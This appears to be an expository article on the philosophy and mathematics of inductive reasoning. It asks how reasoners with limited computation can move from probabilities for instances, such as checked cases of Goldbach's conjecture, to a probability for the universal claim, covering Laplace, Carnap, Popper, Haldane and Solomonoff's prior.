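# How reasoners with limited computation form beliefs about universal claims from beliefs about instances

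## Universal claims, their instances and reasoners with limited computing power

A universal claim is a sentence of the form "for every natural number n, φ(n)", written ∀n φ(n), where φ is a property of numbers. Its instances are the sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Mathematicians believe many universal claims that nobody has proved, usually in part because a great many instances have turned out true. Since the middle of the twentieth century, logicians and philosophers have tried to work out what sort of reasoning this is. They consider a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences but can check only finitely many of them, and ask how it should get from probabilities for the instances to a probability for the universal claim.

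An obvious example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which goes back to a letter Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742. To put it in the form above, let φ(n) be "2n + 4 is a sum of two primes". Then φ(0) is true because 4 = 2 + 2, and φ(2) is true because 8 = 3 + 5. Any single instance is routine to check. A program subtracts each smaller prime from the even number and tests whether the result is also prime. Computers have checked every even number above 2 and below 4 × 10^18, about two billion billion instances, without finding a counterexample, but there is still no proof.

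The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) is a less natural example but in some ways a more useful one, because logicians know exactly what is provable about it. PA is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers, consisting of basic facts about successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction. It is consistent if no proof from these axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Let φ(k) be "no proof of at most k symbols derives a contradiction in PA". The universal claim ∀k φ(k) is then the consistency of PA, written Con(PA). Each instance is again checkable, since there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols and a program can check whether a given string is a proof.

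C_n is the conjunction of the first n instances, φ(0) to φ(n−1). For Goldbach's conjecture, C_n is a long list of separate facts, but for Con(PA) it is equivalent to its last member, because a proof of at most 5 symbols is also a proof of at most 6 symbols.

### What finitely many cases can settle

Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by the quantifiers in front of a formula φ that a finite computation can check for any given numbers. A Π1 sentence is a universal claim of the form "for every n, φ(n)". Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) are both Π1. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is an n such that φ(n)". The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1. For example, to deny Goldbach's conjecture is to claim that some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes.

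A program can check the instances of a Π1 sentence in order and stop at the first false one. If the universal claim is false, the program eventually stops, and the instance it stops at refutes the claim. If the claim is true, the program runs forever. While the program is still running, its results so far don't show whether there is no counterexample or one further on, so no finite number of instances verifies the claim.

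Checking instances cannot even refute the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every x there is a prime p above x such that p + 2 is also prime. A sentence of this form, "for every x there is a y such that...", is Π2, and its instances are Σ1 sentences. A search quickly confirms the instance for x = 100 by finding 101 and 103. If the instance for some x were false, the search for a twin pair above x would never end, and knowing this would require establishing another universal claim, that no twin primes lie beyond x. A reasoner who checks a Π2 sentence in this way can confirm its true instances but cannot observe that an instance is false.

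### Truth, proof and non-standard numbers

A sentence of arithmetic is true when it holds of the standard numbers, which are those reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. It is provable in PA when it can be derived from the axioms. For Σ1 sentences, truth and provability coincide, provided that PA proves nothing false, because if some number has the checkable property φ, PA can prove this by carrying out the calculation. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, since the negation of such a sentence is a true Σ1 sentence. If someone showed that PA neither proves nor refutes Goldbach's conjecture, that would establish the conjecture, because PA would refute it if it were false.

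PA can prove every instance of a true Π1 sentence without proving the sentence itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove Con(PA). Yet PA proves each instance of Con(PA), where instance n is the statement that no string of at most n symbols is a proof of a contradiction. One way to prove instance n is to list all these strings and check each one. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are already about 10^65 strings of length 50, and *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes the length of such brute-force proofs as exponential in n. Pudlák showed, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recounts, that for a large class of natural theories the length of the theory's own shortest proof of instance n grows only polynomially in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a lower bound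 of n^ε symbols on the length of these shortest proofs, for some ε > 0.

A reasoner who trusts PA can prove the instances with fairly little computation. A reasoner who trusts only some weaker system may need much more. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a mathematician who finds only the finite instances meaningful and wants them proved in such a system. Pudlák and others conjecture that the proofs she needs grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the contradictions they rule out. The conjecture is open, but if it is true, any proof that one can show her rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, and so gives her little reason to stop looking for longer contradictions.

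PA can prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and all the rest and still leave ∀k φ(k) undecided, because its axioms don't pin down the standard numbers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any sentence that PA doesn't prove is false in some model of PA, that is, in some structure that satisfies all its axioms. A model in which Con(PA) is false contains an element c for which "some proof of at most c symbols derives a contradiction" holds. This c can't be a standard number k, since PA proves φ(k) and a model satisfies every theorem. So c is larger than every standard number. Such an element is called a non-standard number, and the "proof" that goes with it is not a string that anyone could write down. Within the model, c still has a successor and a remainder on division by 7, and it obeys induction like every other element. A universal claim can therefore be false in a model of PA even though it holds for every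 number a reasoner could check.

### Coherent probabilities and logical omniscience

Let P assign to every sentence a number from 0 to 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls P coherent with respect to a base theory such as PA if every theorem gets probability 1 and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Two familiar rules follow. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, because the theory proves that exactly one of them is true. And if the theory proves that φ implies ψ, it also proves that φ and not-ψ are not both true, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) is at most 1 and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

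A completion of PA is a consistent theory that extends PA and decides every sentence. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent P always amounts to a probability measure over completions, where P(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn at random contains φ. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) goes in the other direction, first assigning probabilities to the possible interpretations of the language and then deriving those of the sentences. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes a coherent reasoner's uncertainty about arithmetic as uncertainty over which model of PA is the real one. If such a reasoner comes to accept Con(PA), it discards the models in which PA is inconsistent and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

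A coherent P gives every theorem probability 1, because every completion contains every theorem. PA can prove the output of any computation that halts, so a coherent P is never uncertain about such an output. Yuan's example is the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, whereas a coherent P gives one of them 1 and the other nine 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives the same problem from the rule about implication. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

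Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace its recognition at least to I. J. Good in 1950. The usual defence of coherence is that a bookmaker can sell an incoherent reasoner a set of bets that is certain to lose. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that when the bets concern logic, the bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. By that standard, anyone who doesn't know every mathematical truth is irrational, which seems a good reason to weaken the standard.

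A coherent reasoner can't learn whether Goldbach's conjecture is true by checking even numbers. If the conjecture is true, each instance is a theorem, so a coherent P gives every C_n probability 1 from the outset. Checking another even number then can't change P(∀n φ(n)), because conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes nothing. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, so P gives it probability 0 from the outset. To learn from instances, a reasoner needs either gaps in its logical knowledge or instances that the axioms leave open, such as whether the fiftieth swan observed is white.

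### Three grades of accessibility

A reasoner with limited computing power can at best approach a coherent P gradually. Let P_n be its probabilities after n stages of computation and P_∞ their limit. The reasoner's achievable results depend on how hard the target is to compute, and three grades of difficulty matter.

P is computable if some program, given a sentence φ and a number m, halts with a fraction within 2^−m of P(φ). It is limit-computable, or Δ2, if some program, given φ, outputs an endless sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ). The program need not give a bound on when the guesses settle. P is arithmetically definable if some formula in the language of arithmetic defines its values, however many quantifiers the formula needs. Every computable P is limit-computable, and every limit-computable P is arithmetically definable. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines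 the assignment that gives 1 to the true sentences of arithmetic and 0 to the false ones, so that assignment belongs to none of the three classes.

No coherent P is computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* roughly as follows. Given a program for P, a second program can go through all sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, so that the conjunction of all choices so far keeps a positive probability. At least one of the two options always does, and the program can find it by calculating both probabilities to more and more digits until one clearly exceeds 0. The choices form a computable completion of PA, which is impossible by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

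Limit-computable coherent assignments exist. One construction goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can't carry this out directly, because no program can determine in general that a refutation will never be found. But it can accept a sentence provisionally, keep searching, and revise if it finds a refutation. Its answer for any one sentence changes only finitely many times. The result is a single completion of PA, so every probability is 0 or 1. A weighted average of several completions gives values in between.

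Mercier and colleagues see little value in this, because at no finite stage does the reasoner know whether its current guess is near the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They judge such a probability no more useful than one that arithmetic cannot define. This seems right as an objection to consulting P_∞. It matters less if the P_n are themselves sensible, but convergence to a coherent limit doesn't guarantee that. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a program could assign arbitrary probabilities to a sentence until it finds a proof, then jump to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors are one attempt to require more, namely that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's belief states without limit.

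### A ceiling and no floor

Every method for getting from instances to universal claims starts from one inequality. The universal claim ∀n φ(n) implies each C_n, so for a coherent P

P(∀n φ(n)) ≤ P(C_n) for every n.

A reasoner needs very little logic to respect this, since the implication has a short, mechanical proof for each n. Because C_(n+1) implies C_n, the values P(C_n) never increase as n grows. They therefore have a limit, which is an upper bound on the probability of the universal claim and is 0 if any instance is refuted.

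Coherence allows P(∀n φ(n)) to be lower than the limit of P(C_n). That limit is the chance that a randomly drawn completion contains every instance. Some completions contain every instance and also the negation of the universal claim, and their total probability is the gap between the limit and P(∀n φ(n)). The Gaifman condition requires this gap to be zero, but coherence alone doesn't. For example, take one completion of PA that contains Con(PA) and another that contains its negation, and give them weights w and 1 − w. Both contain φ(k) for every standard k, so P(C_n) = 1 for every n, while P(Con(PA)) is w, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

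## Why confidence in every instance does not add up to confidence in the universal claim

The probability of the universal claim can be no higher than the limit of P(C_n), and that limit can be 0 even if the reasoner is nearly certain of every instance. The limit depends on how the reasoner's doubts about separate instances combine.

### Independent instances

Two sentences are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both are true is then the product of their probabilities. If all the instances are independent and each has probability 0.999, then P(C_n) = 0.999^n, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 instances and about 0.00005 for 10,000, and tends to 0. The universal claim can't be more probable than any C_n, so its probability is 0. The same happens with any constant probability below 1, but more slowly the closer it is to 1.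 A reasoner who had treated the two billion billion checked instances of Goldbach's conjecture as independent and equally likely would have had to give each one a probability of being false of at most about 3.5 × 10^−19 to give at least even odds that all of them were true.

A reasoner can do better if its doubts shrink. Write ε_n for the doubt about φ(n), that is, 1 − P(φ(n)), and suppose that every ε_n is below 1. For independent instances,

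P(C_n) = (1 − ε_0)(1 − ε_1)…(1 − ε_(n−1)).

The limit of this product is above 0 exactly when the sum ε_0 + ε_1 + ε_2 + … is finite.

To prove this, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x, P(C_n) is at most e^(−(ε_0 + … + ε_(n−1))), which tends to 0. Now suppose that the sum is finite. Because (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab ≥ 1 − a − b, and the same step works for further factors, a product of factors 1 − ε_i is at least 1 minus the sum of its ε_i. For some N, the ε_i from N onwards add up to at most 1/2, so any product of the factors from N onwards is at least 1/2. The first N factors are all positive, so their product is positive, and the limit of P(C_n) is at least half that product.

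Suppose the doubts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have an infinite sum. The product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … cancels to P(C_n) = 1/(n+1), which tends to 0. If the doubts are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, about 0.64. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … cancels to P(C_n) = (n+2)/(2n+2), which tends to 1/2. In both cases the reasoner becomes almost certain of individual instances. By the millionth, the doubt is about one in a million in the first case and one in a million million in the second. So confidence in the instances has to approach certainty quickly. Number theorists use the same kind of sum to estimate how many counterexamples a conjecture has.

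The limit of 1/2 is only an upper bound, and coherence alone would allow the universal claim a lower probability. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axiomatisation of probability theory includes an axiom that rules this out. Under this axiom, as Psillos and Stergiou state it in *Probability and induction*, if each event in a sequence contains the next and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities tend to 0. The events "C_n is true but the universal claim is false" form such a sequence, provided that the instances cover everything the universal claim is about. A reasoner who accepts the axiom therefore gives the universal claim a probability of exactly 1/2 in the second example.

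### When one instance bears on another

Without independence, the probabilities of the instances settle much less. C_n is false only if at least one of the first n instances is false, and the probability of "A or B" is never more than P(A) + P(B). It follows that

P(C_n) ≥ 1 − (ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_(n−1)).

Mathematicians call this the union bound. In the other direction, C_n implies each of its members, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

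If 1,000 instances each have probability 0.999, the probability that they are all true can be as low as 0, the limit set by the union bound, or as high as 0.999, the probability of any single instance. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, and let φ(k) be "ticket k loses". Each instance has probability 0.999, but they can't all be true. Now suppose a foundry casts 1,000 bells from one mould, which has a 0.001 chance of a flaw that would spoil every bell, and let φ(k) be "bell k is sound". If nothing else can spoil a bell, each instance again has probability 0.999, and so does the claim that all the bells are sound. Mixing the two set-ups can give any value in between.

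If a high probability is enough for accepting a sentence, one should accept of each lottery ticket that it will lose, and so apparently accept that no ticket will win. Henry Kyburg made this paradox about belief prominent in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the first version might be from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used it in 1950 to question acting as if highly likely statements were certain.

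The summability test can also fail in both directions when the instances are dependent. In the lottery, let φ(k) be trivially true for every k that isn't a ticket number. The doubts then add up to 1, which is finite, but the universal claim is certainly false. If the foundry casts bells from the same mould forever, there is a 0.999 chance that all the bells are sound, even though the doubts add up to infinity. A reasoner who knows only the instance probabilities can be sure of a positive limit only if the doubts add up to less than 1. To guarantee a limit of at least 0.9, the doubts about the infinitely many instances must total at most 0.1.

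The gap is wider in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Psillos and Stergiou point out that equal probabilities for infinitely many exclusive cases can't add up to 1, since the total is 0 if each probability is 0 and infinite otherwise. Kolmogorov's axiom therefore excludes such a lottery. A reasoner who gives up the axiom can assign each ticket probability 0, and is then certain that any given ticket will lose but also certain that one of them will win.

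### Laplace's rule of succession

So far the reasoner hasn't learned anything along the way. Someone who has seen a million white swans and no others would normally be more confident about the next swan than someone who has seen two. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, which is P(A and B)/P(B). Then for any coherent P, with or without independence,

P(C_n) = P(φ(0)) × P(φ(1) | C_1) × … × P(φ(n−1) | C_(n−1)).

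This is again a product of numbers below 1, so the summability test applies, now to the doubt about φ(i) that remains once all the earlier instances have turned out true. P(C_n) stays bounded away from 0 exactly when these remaining doubts have a finite sum.

Under the best-known rule for learning from repeated successes, they don't. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an event that has the same unknown chance x of success on every trial, and treated all values of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given x, the first n trials all succeed with probability x^n. The average of x^n over all values of x is 1/(n+1), so P(C_n) = 1/(n+1). Dividing P(C_(n+1)) by P(C_n) gives the probability that the next trial succeeds after n successes in a row:

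(n+1)/(n+2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. In the same way, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is P(C_(n+m))/P(C_n), or

(n+1)/(n+m+1).

Under Laplace's rule, after a million successes the next trial succeeds with probability 1,000,001/1,000,002, or about 0.999999. The probability that the next million trials all succeed is 1,000,001/2,000,001, or about 1/2, and for the next billion it is about 0.001. This probability approaches 0 as the run gets longer. The universal claim implies success in runs of every length, so its probability is 0, no matter how many successes have been observed. The probability that a run of successes is followed by another of the same length is about 1/2 even for fairly short runs. After ten successes, the next ten all succeed with probability 11/21.

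The remaining doubt after n successes is 1/(n+2), which gives the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 again, with its infinite sum. The problem also shows up in the distribution over x. If x is below 1, an endless run of successes has probability 0, so the universal claim has positive probability only if x = 1 does. Laplace's uniform distribution gives every value of x probability 0, and successes shift the distribution towards 1 without ever giving x = 1 a positive probability. The same is true of other smooth distributions. Priors that give the universal claim a positive probability do so by giving x = 1 some weight from the start.

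John Maynard Keynes thought the rule was inconsistent. Psillos and Stergiou report his objection that Laplace begins by treating every value of the event's probability as equally likely, but ends by giving the event a probability of 1/2 before any trial. A natural reply is that these are different probabilities. The unknown x is the set-up's chance of producing the event, and 1/2 is the reasoner's average over the possible values of x. This removes the contradiction but gives no reason to prefer the uniform distribution.

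### Carnap and the next instance

In his work on inductive logic, Carnap tried to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. His method, as Psillos and Stergiou describe it, starts with a list of "state descriptions", each of which specifies which properties every individual has. With three swans and the single property of being white, there are eight. A reasoner that makes the obvious choice and gives each a probability of 1/8 can't learn anything about unseen swans from the ones it has seen. After it sees two white swans, the probability that the third is white is still 1/2.

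Carnap therefore divided the probability equally among the possible numbers of white swans, here 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then split each share equally among the state descriptions with that number. The description in which all three are white gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions with two white swans gets 1/12. If the first two swans are white, the third is now white with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. This agrees with Laplace's rule, which is a theorem of Carnap's system.

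If there are N swans and the reasoner has seen s of them, all white, the probability that all N are white is (s+1)/(N+1). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap defined the probability of a universal sentence over an infinite domain as the limit of its probabilities over larger and larger finite domains. For any fixed s, this limit is 0, so the claim that all swans are white has probability 0 in an infinite domain.

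Carnap later described a range of inductive methods, with a parameter λ that controls how slowly the reasoner learns. For a single property like whiteness, the probability of another success after n successes in a row is (n + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. The remaining doubt is (λ/2)/(n + λ), and for every positive λ these doubts have an infinite sum, so the universal claim still has probability 0. But a small λ can make the decline extremely slow. With λ = 0.01, P(C_n) falls roughly as n^(−0.005), so n has to grow by a factor of about 10^200 before P(C_n) drops to a tenth of its value. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the zero about any number of instances that anyone could observe. If λ = 0, the universal claim can have positive probability, because a single white swan makes the reasoner certain that every later swan will be white. Carnap objected to this rule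 because it gives certainty even on a small sample.

Carnap accepted that a universal law has probability 0 and denied that this mattered. He argued that an engineer who calls a physical law very reliable means that this bridge won't be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be. The engineer isn't offering to bet that the law has no exception anywhere in space and time. Carnap called the probability that a new individual conforms to the law its "instance confirmation", and this can approach 1 while the probability of the law itself stays at 0. Instance confirmation also lets a scientist choose between two rival laws that both have probability 0. Keynes had earlier taken a similar view, reading "all As are Bs" as the claim that any given A is probably a B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* attributes to both John Stuart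 Mill and Carnap the view that induction goes primarily from observed cases to a new one, with the general law as a dispensable middle step.

This works for the engineer as long as the new cases are few compared with the old ones. After 1,000 sound bridges, and with no other evidence, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 0.999 that the next bridge will be sound and 0.99 that the next ten will all be, but only about 0.5 that the next thousand will all be. So confidence in Carnap's thousand years of bridges would require far more past observations than confidence in his single bridge does.

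The reply seems much less satisfactory in mathematics. If a universal claim has probability 0, its negation has probability 1. A reasoner who applied Laplace's rule to Goldbach's conjecture would therefore be almost sure that the next even number satisfies it, but completely sure that some even number is a counterexample. The reasoner also couldn't calculate how probable anything is given the conjecture, because that would mean dividing by 0. Yet mathematicians regularly ask what would follow if an unproved conjecture were true, and some would bet that one is true.

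### Popper's case for zero

Karl Popper thought that zero was the correct probability for every universal law in an infinite universe, and that this counted against the whole idea of inductive probability. If a law has probability 0 before any evidence, conditioning on evidence of positive probability leaves it at 0. Popper concluded that scientists should look for laws that rule out a lot and then survive severe tests, rather than for probable laws. He called laws that survived such tests corroborated.

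Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, sets out the main argument with three premises. The first is that the probability of the law is the limit of P(C_n), where C_n is the conjunction of the first n instances. The second is that all instances have the same probability p, since nothing distinguishes one individual from another in advance. The third is that the instances are independent. It follows that P(C_n) = p^n, which tends to 0 unless p = 1. Popper ruled out p = 1 because the law would then be certain before anyone had observed anything. If this held for laws in general, "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" would both be certain, and so it would be certain that there are no swans.

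This argument depends mainly on the assumption that instances are independent, which someone who believes in learning from instances denies. Popper defended the assumption by arguing that pure logic doesn't connect one swan to another. He thought that letting a white swan raise the probability that the next one is white assumes a hidden law of nature. He has a point, in that the probability axioms don't require observed instances to support new ones. Howson (2013), in *Hume's theorem*, likewise argues that the probability calculus supports David Hume's argument against induction. But the axioms don't require independence either. Independence doesn't look like a neutral starting point, because a reasoner who adopts it has decided in advance that no number of white swans will be evidence about the color of the next one.

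Popper also gave a version of the argument that doesn't assume independence. Suppose that among n swans every possible number of white ones, from 0 to n, is equally likely. Then the probability that all n are white is 1/(n+1), which again tends to 0 as n grows. This is Laplace's assumption under another description, and it is stronger than treating the swans alike. The bells from a single mould are also treated alike, but the probability that the first n are sound stays at 0.999 as n grows.

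Langtry goes further and tries to show that independence contradicts Popper's other premises. For a property A and an individual k, the sentence "k lacks A" is equivalent to a universal claim, "for every x, if x is k, then x lacks A". If Popper's premises hold for every universal claim, this one must have probability 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because by symmetry every individual would then be certain to lack A, and Popper allows some probability that something has it. So it is 0, and by symmetry every individual is certain to have A. The probability that something lacks A is then 0. But Popper's argument also gives probability 0 to the claim that everything has A, and the two probabilities should add up to 1.

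This refutes the principle that a universal claim's instances are independent however the claim is phrased. It seems less damaging to independence for simple claims about swans. Only one individual is k, so at most one instance of the rewritten claim can be false, and there was no reason to expect such instances to be independent. But a coherent P can make the colours of different swans independent, as it does when it weights all state descriptions equally. Popper could have limited his premise to such cases, although he would still have needed a reason why a rational reasoner must start by assuming independence.

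Contessa (2006), in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, also disputes the argument, challenging the general validity of two of its three assumptions. A reply in the same journal issue, *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006), argues that Popper was objecting to equating logical probability with degree of confirmation, and that his objection doesn't depend on the universe being infinite. The reply offers a refined argument that requires only that some laws have probability 0 on any finite evidence. This premise is much weaker than Popper's and allows "all swans are white" to have a positive probability.

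## Prior probabilities that let observed instances confirm a universal claim

Under Laplace's uniform distribution, a universal claim has probability 0 however many instances fit it. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out that, under the same distribution, the claim that every member of a finite population has some property stays improbable until someone has examined nearly all of them. The physicist Harold Jeffreys later called this preposterous, because it would mean that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees always bear apples. He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch replied to Broad in three papers between 1919 and 1923. They proposed giving the general law a positive prior probability that doesn't depend on the size of the population (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*).

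### Half the weight on the law

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a concrete rule in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, work through the simplest case. The reasoner gives probability 1/2 to the universal claim and the other 1/2 to Laplace's set-up, with its uniform distribution over the unknown chance x. The first n instances all succeed with probability 1 if the claim is true and 1/(n+1) under Laplace's set-up, so

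P(C_n) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1) = (n+2)/(2n+2).

Dividing the initial 1/2 by this gives the probability of the universal claim after n successes:

P(∀n φ(n) | C_n) = (n+1)/(n+2).

After 98 successes it is 99/100. Laplace's rule gives the same number, but only for the next instance.

After n successes, the probability that the next instance fails is now 1/(n+2)², compared with 1/(n+2) under Laplace's rule. These probabilities have a finite sum, and P(C_n) tends to 1/2, the initial probability of the universal claim. Long runs of successes also become much more probable. After ten successes, the probability that the next eleven instances all succeed is 1/2 under Laplace's rule and 23/24 under Haldane's.

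If the universal claim starts with probability k instead of 1/2, then after n successes it has probability k(n+1)/(kn+1). This tends to 1 as n grows for any positive k, but slowly when k is small. With k = 0.001 it takes 98,900 successes to reach 0.99, and with k at one in a million it takes about 99 million.

The n successes multiply the odds on the claim by n+1, because they are certain if it is true and have probability 1/(n+1) otherwise. This multiplier, called a Bayes factor, depends on what the reasoner expects if the claim is false. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider a distribution for x with density αx^(α−1), which gives a factor of n/α + 1 and is concentrated near x = 1 when α is large. With α = 100, the reasoner expects a false claim to hold in about 99% of cases, and needs 9,800 successes rather than 98 to raise the claim's probability from 1/2 to 0.99.

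Sometimes background knowledge determines the initial weight. One of Haldane's examples was a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11/12 of cases. When they do, the chance x of a "cross-over", a new combination of the two traits, is exactly 1/2. Haldane therefore put a weight of 11/12 on x = 1/2 and spread the rest over smaller values. If 160 of 400 seedlings are cross-overs, the weight on x = 1/2 falls to 0.028, so evidence can greatly reduce even a large initial weight.

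Haldane thought that Goldbach's conjecture also deserved a positive initial probability, as did the claim that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Neither claim has a chromosome count to fix its initial probability. The hydrogen claim was refuted almost immediately, when Harold Urey and his colleagues reported deuterium, which has an atomic weight of about 2.01.

The mixture seems a poor fit for arithmetic whatever the initial weight, because it treats the instances as interchangeable. If the universal claim is false, x is certain to be below 1, so a fixed share of all instances fail. The mixture therefore gives probability 0 to the possibility that a conjecture has exactly one counterexample, or infinitely many that become ever rarer. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a property can have a limiting frequency of 1 and still have infinitely many exceptions. The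 claim "n is not prime", for example, fails infinitely often, although the share of primes among the first N numbers tends to 0 as N grows. In the 1930s mathematicians proved that the share of even numbers that violate Goldbach's conjecture also tends to 0. A reasoner who used Haldane's mixture and then learned of this theorem would become certain of the conjecture, although the theorem doesn't justify certainty.

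### Several possible laws

A reasoner who takes "all swans are white" seriously should presumably also consider "no swan is white". In 1933 Jeffreys gave each of these two extremes a probability of 1/3 and left 1/3 for everything else. In his later book, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he reserved a total probability of 2k for the extremes but also included them among the possibilities that shared the rest. A finite population could then be uniform because of a general rule or by accident. The review calls this illogical because the alternative to a hypothesis then includes the hypothesis itself. The objection is fair if the hypothesis is only that all the swans are white, but less so if it is that some law makes them white.

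Jaakko Hintikka developed a more general system in 1966. He started from statements that specify exactly which kinds of individual exist. If the kinds are white and non-white swans, there are three such statements: only white swans exist, only non-white swans exist, and both exist. His system has two parameters. As in Carnap's system, λ controls how slowly the reasoner learns. The other parameter, α (unrelated to the α in the density above), controls the statements' initial weights. These weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to the probability that Carnap's rule would give to α individuals all belonging to the kinds that the statement allows.

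With two kinds and λ = 2, Carnap's rule is Laplace's, and the three statements have weights in the ratio 1/(α+1) to 1/(α+1) to 1. The claim that all swans are white then starts at 1/(α+3). After n white swans and no others, for any n above 0, it has probability

(n+1)/(n+α+2).

Setting α = 0 gives Jeffreys's three equal shares. Once a white swan has eliminated "no swan is white", the probability that every swan is white is (n+1)/(n+2), as before. With α = 1 the two laws start at 1/4 each, and it takes 197 white swans rather than 98 to reach a probability of 0.99. In general, α is the number of uniform observations after which the law has a probability of exactly 1/2. As α grows without limit, the initial weights of both laws tend to 0 and the system becomes Carnap's. The value of α doesn't follow from logic and amounts to a judgement about how irregular the world is likely to be.

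When there are more than two kinds, a weaker law can also remain possible after a stronger one is refuted. A black swan refutes "all swans are white", but in Hintikka's system "all swans are white or black" keeps a positive probability until a swan of a third color is observed.

Such priors can also be derived from assumptions about which features of a sample matter. W. E. Johnson found the first such result in the 1920s. He assumed that the order of observations makes no difference, that no finite sequence of observations has probability 0, and that the probability of seeing a given kind next depends only on the sample's size and how many of that kind it contains. If there are at least three kinds, these assumptions imply that either the observations are independent or the reasoner must follow a rule like Carnap's, and universal claims get probability 0.

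The assumption about sample size and counts excludes universal claims. It implies that the next swan is exactly as likely to be black after 100 white swans as after 50 white and 50 grey ones, although only the all-white sample suggests a law. Zabell showed in 1996 that a small change, exempting samples in which everything is of one kind, solves this problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues report that Johnson's proof then extends fairly easily. The resulting priors can put extra weight on universal claims such as "all swans are white". The symmetry assumptions allow this extra weight but don't determine how large it should be.

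### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Observations can follow infinitely many regularities besides "always white". In a sequence of bits, every third bit might be 1, or the 1s might fall exactly on the prime positions. Infinitely many rival laws can't all have the same positive weight. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ranking laws by simplicity and giving them weights that shrink fast enough down the ranking to have a finite sum. Ray Solomonoff made a similar idea precise in 1964 by measuring simplicity in terms of computer programs.

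Take a universal machine, which is one that can run any program, and suppose that it prints its output bit by bit and can't erase anything. Feed it random bits as its program. Solomonoff's prior M(b) for a finite string b is the probability that the output begins with b. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

M(b) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with b,

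where ℓ(p) is the length of p, and p is minimal if no shorter initial part of it would already print b. Strictly speaking, M isn't a probability, because some programs stop printing and the values for b followed by 0 and b followed by 1 can then add up to less than M(b). Rescaling removes this defect.

The prior applies to a universal claim if its instances are written as a sequence of bits, with 1 for each true instance and 0 for each false one. If a program of 20 bits prints 1s forever, the sequence of all 1s has a weight of at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. However many 1s the reasoner has seen, the product of the probabilities it gave them is at least this weight. If d is the reasoner's doubt about a bit, meaning 1 minus the probability it gave to a 1, then 1 − d ≤ e^(−d), so its doubts about all the infinitely many bits add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. This sum is finite,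 so the doubt about the next bit tends to 0. The probability that every bit is 1 also tends to 1, because it equals the weight of the endless sequence divided by the prior probability of n 1s, which falls towards that weight as n grows.

The same argument works for any computable sequence if we replace 20 with the length of the shortest program for that sequence. For example, it works for a sequence of 1s with a single 0 at position one billion. Haldane's mixture excludes sequences of this kind.

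M can't be computed, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print b. A program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may still start printing. A reasoner can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that have printed b so far. This total rises towards M(b), so M is limit-computable, but the reasoner never knows how much further the total will rise.

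### What every computable prior misses

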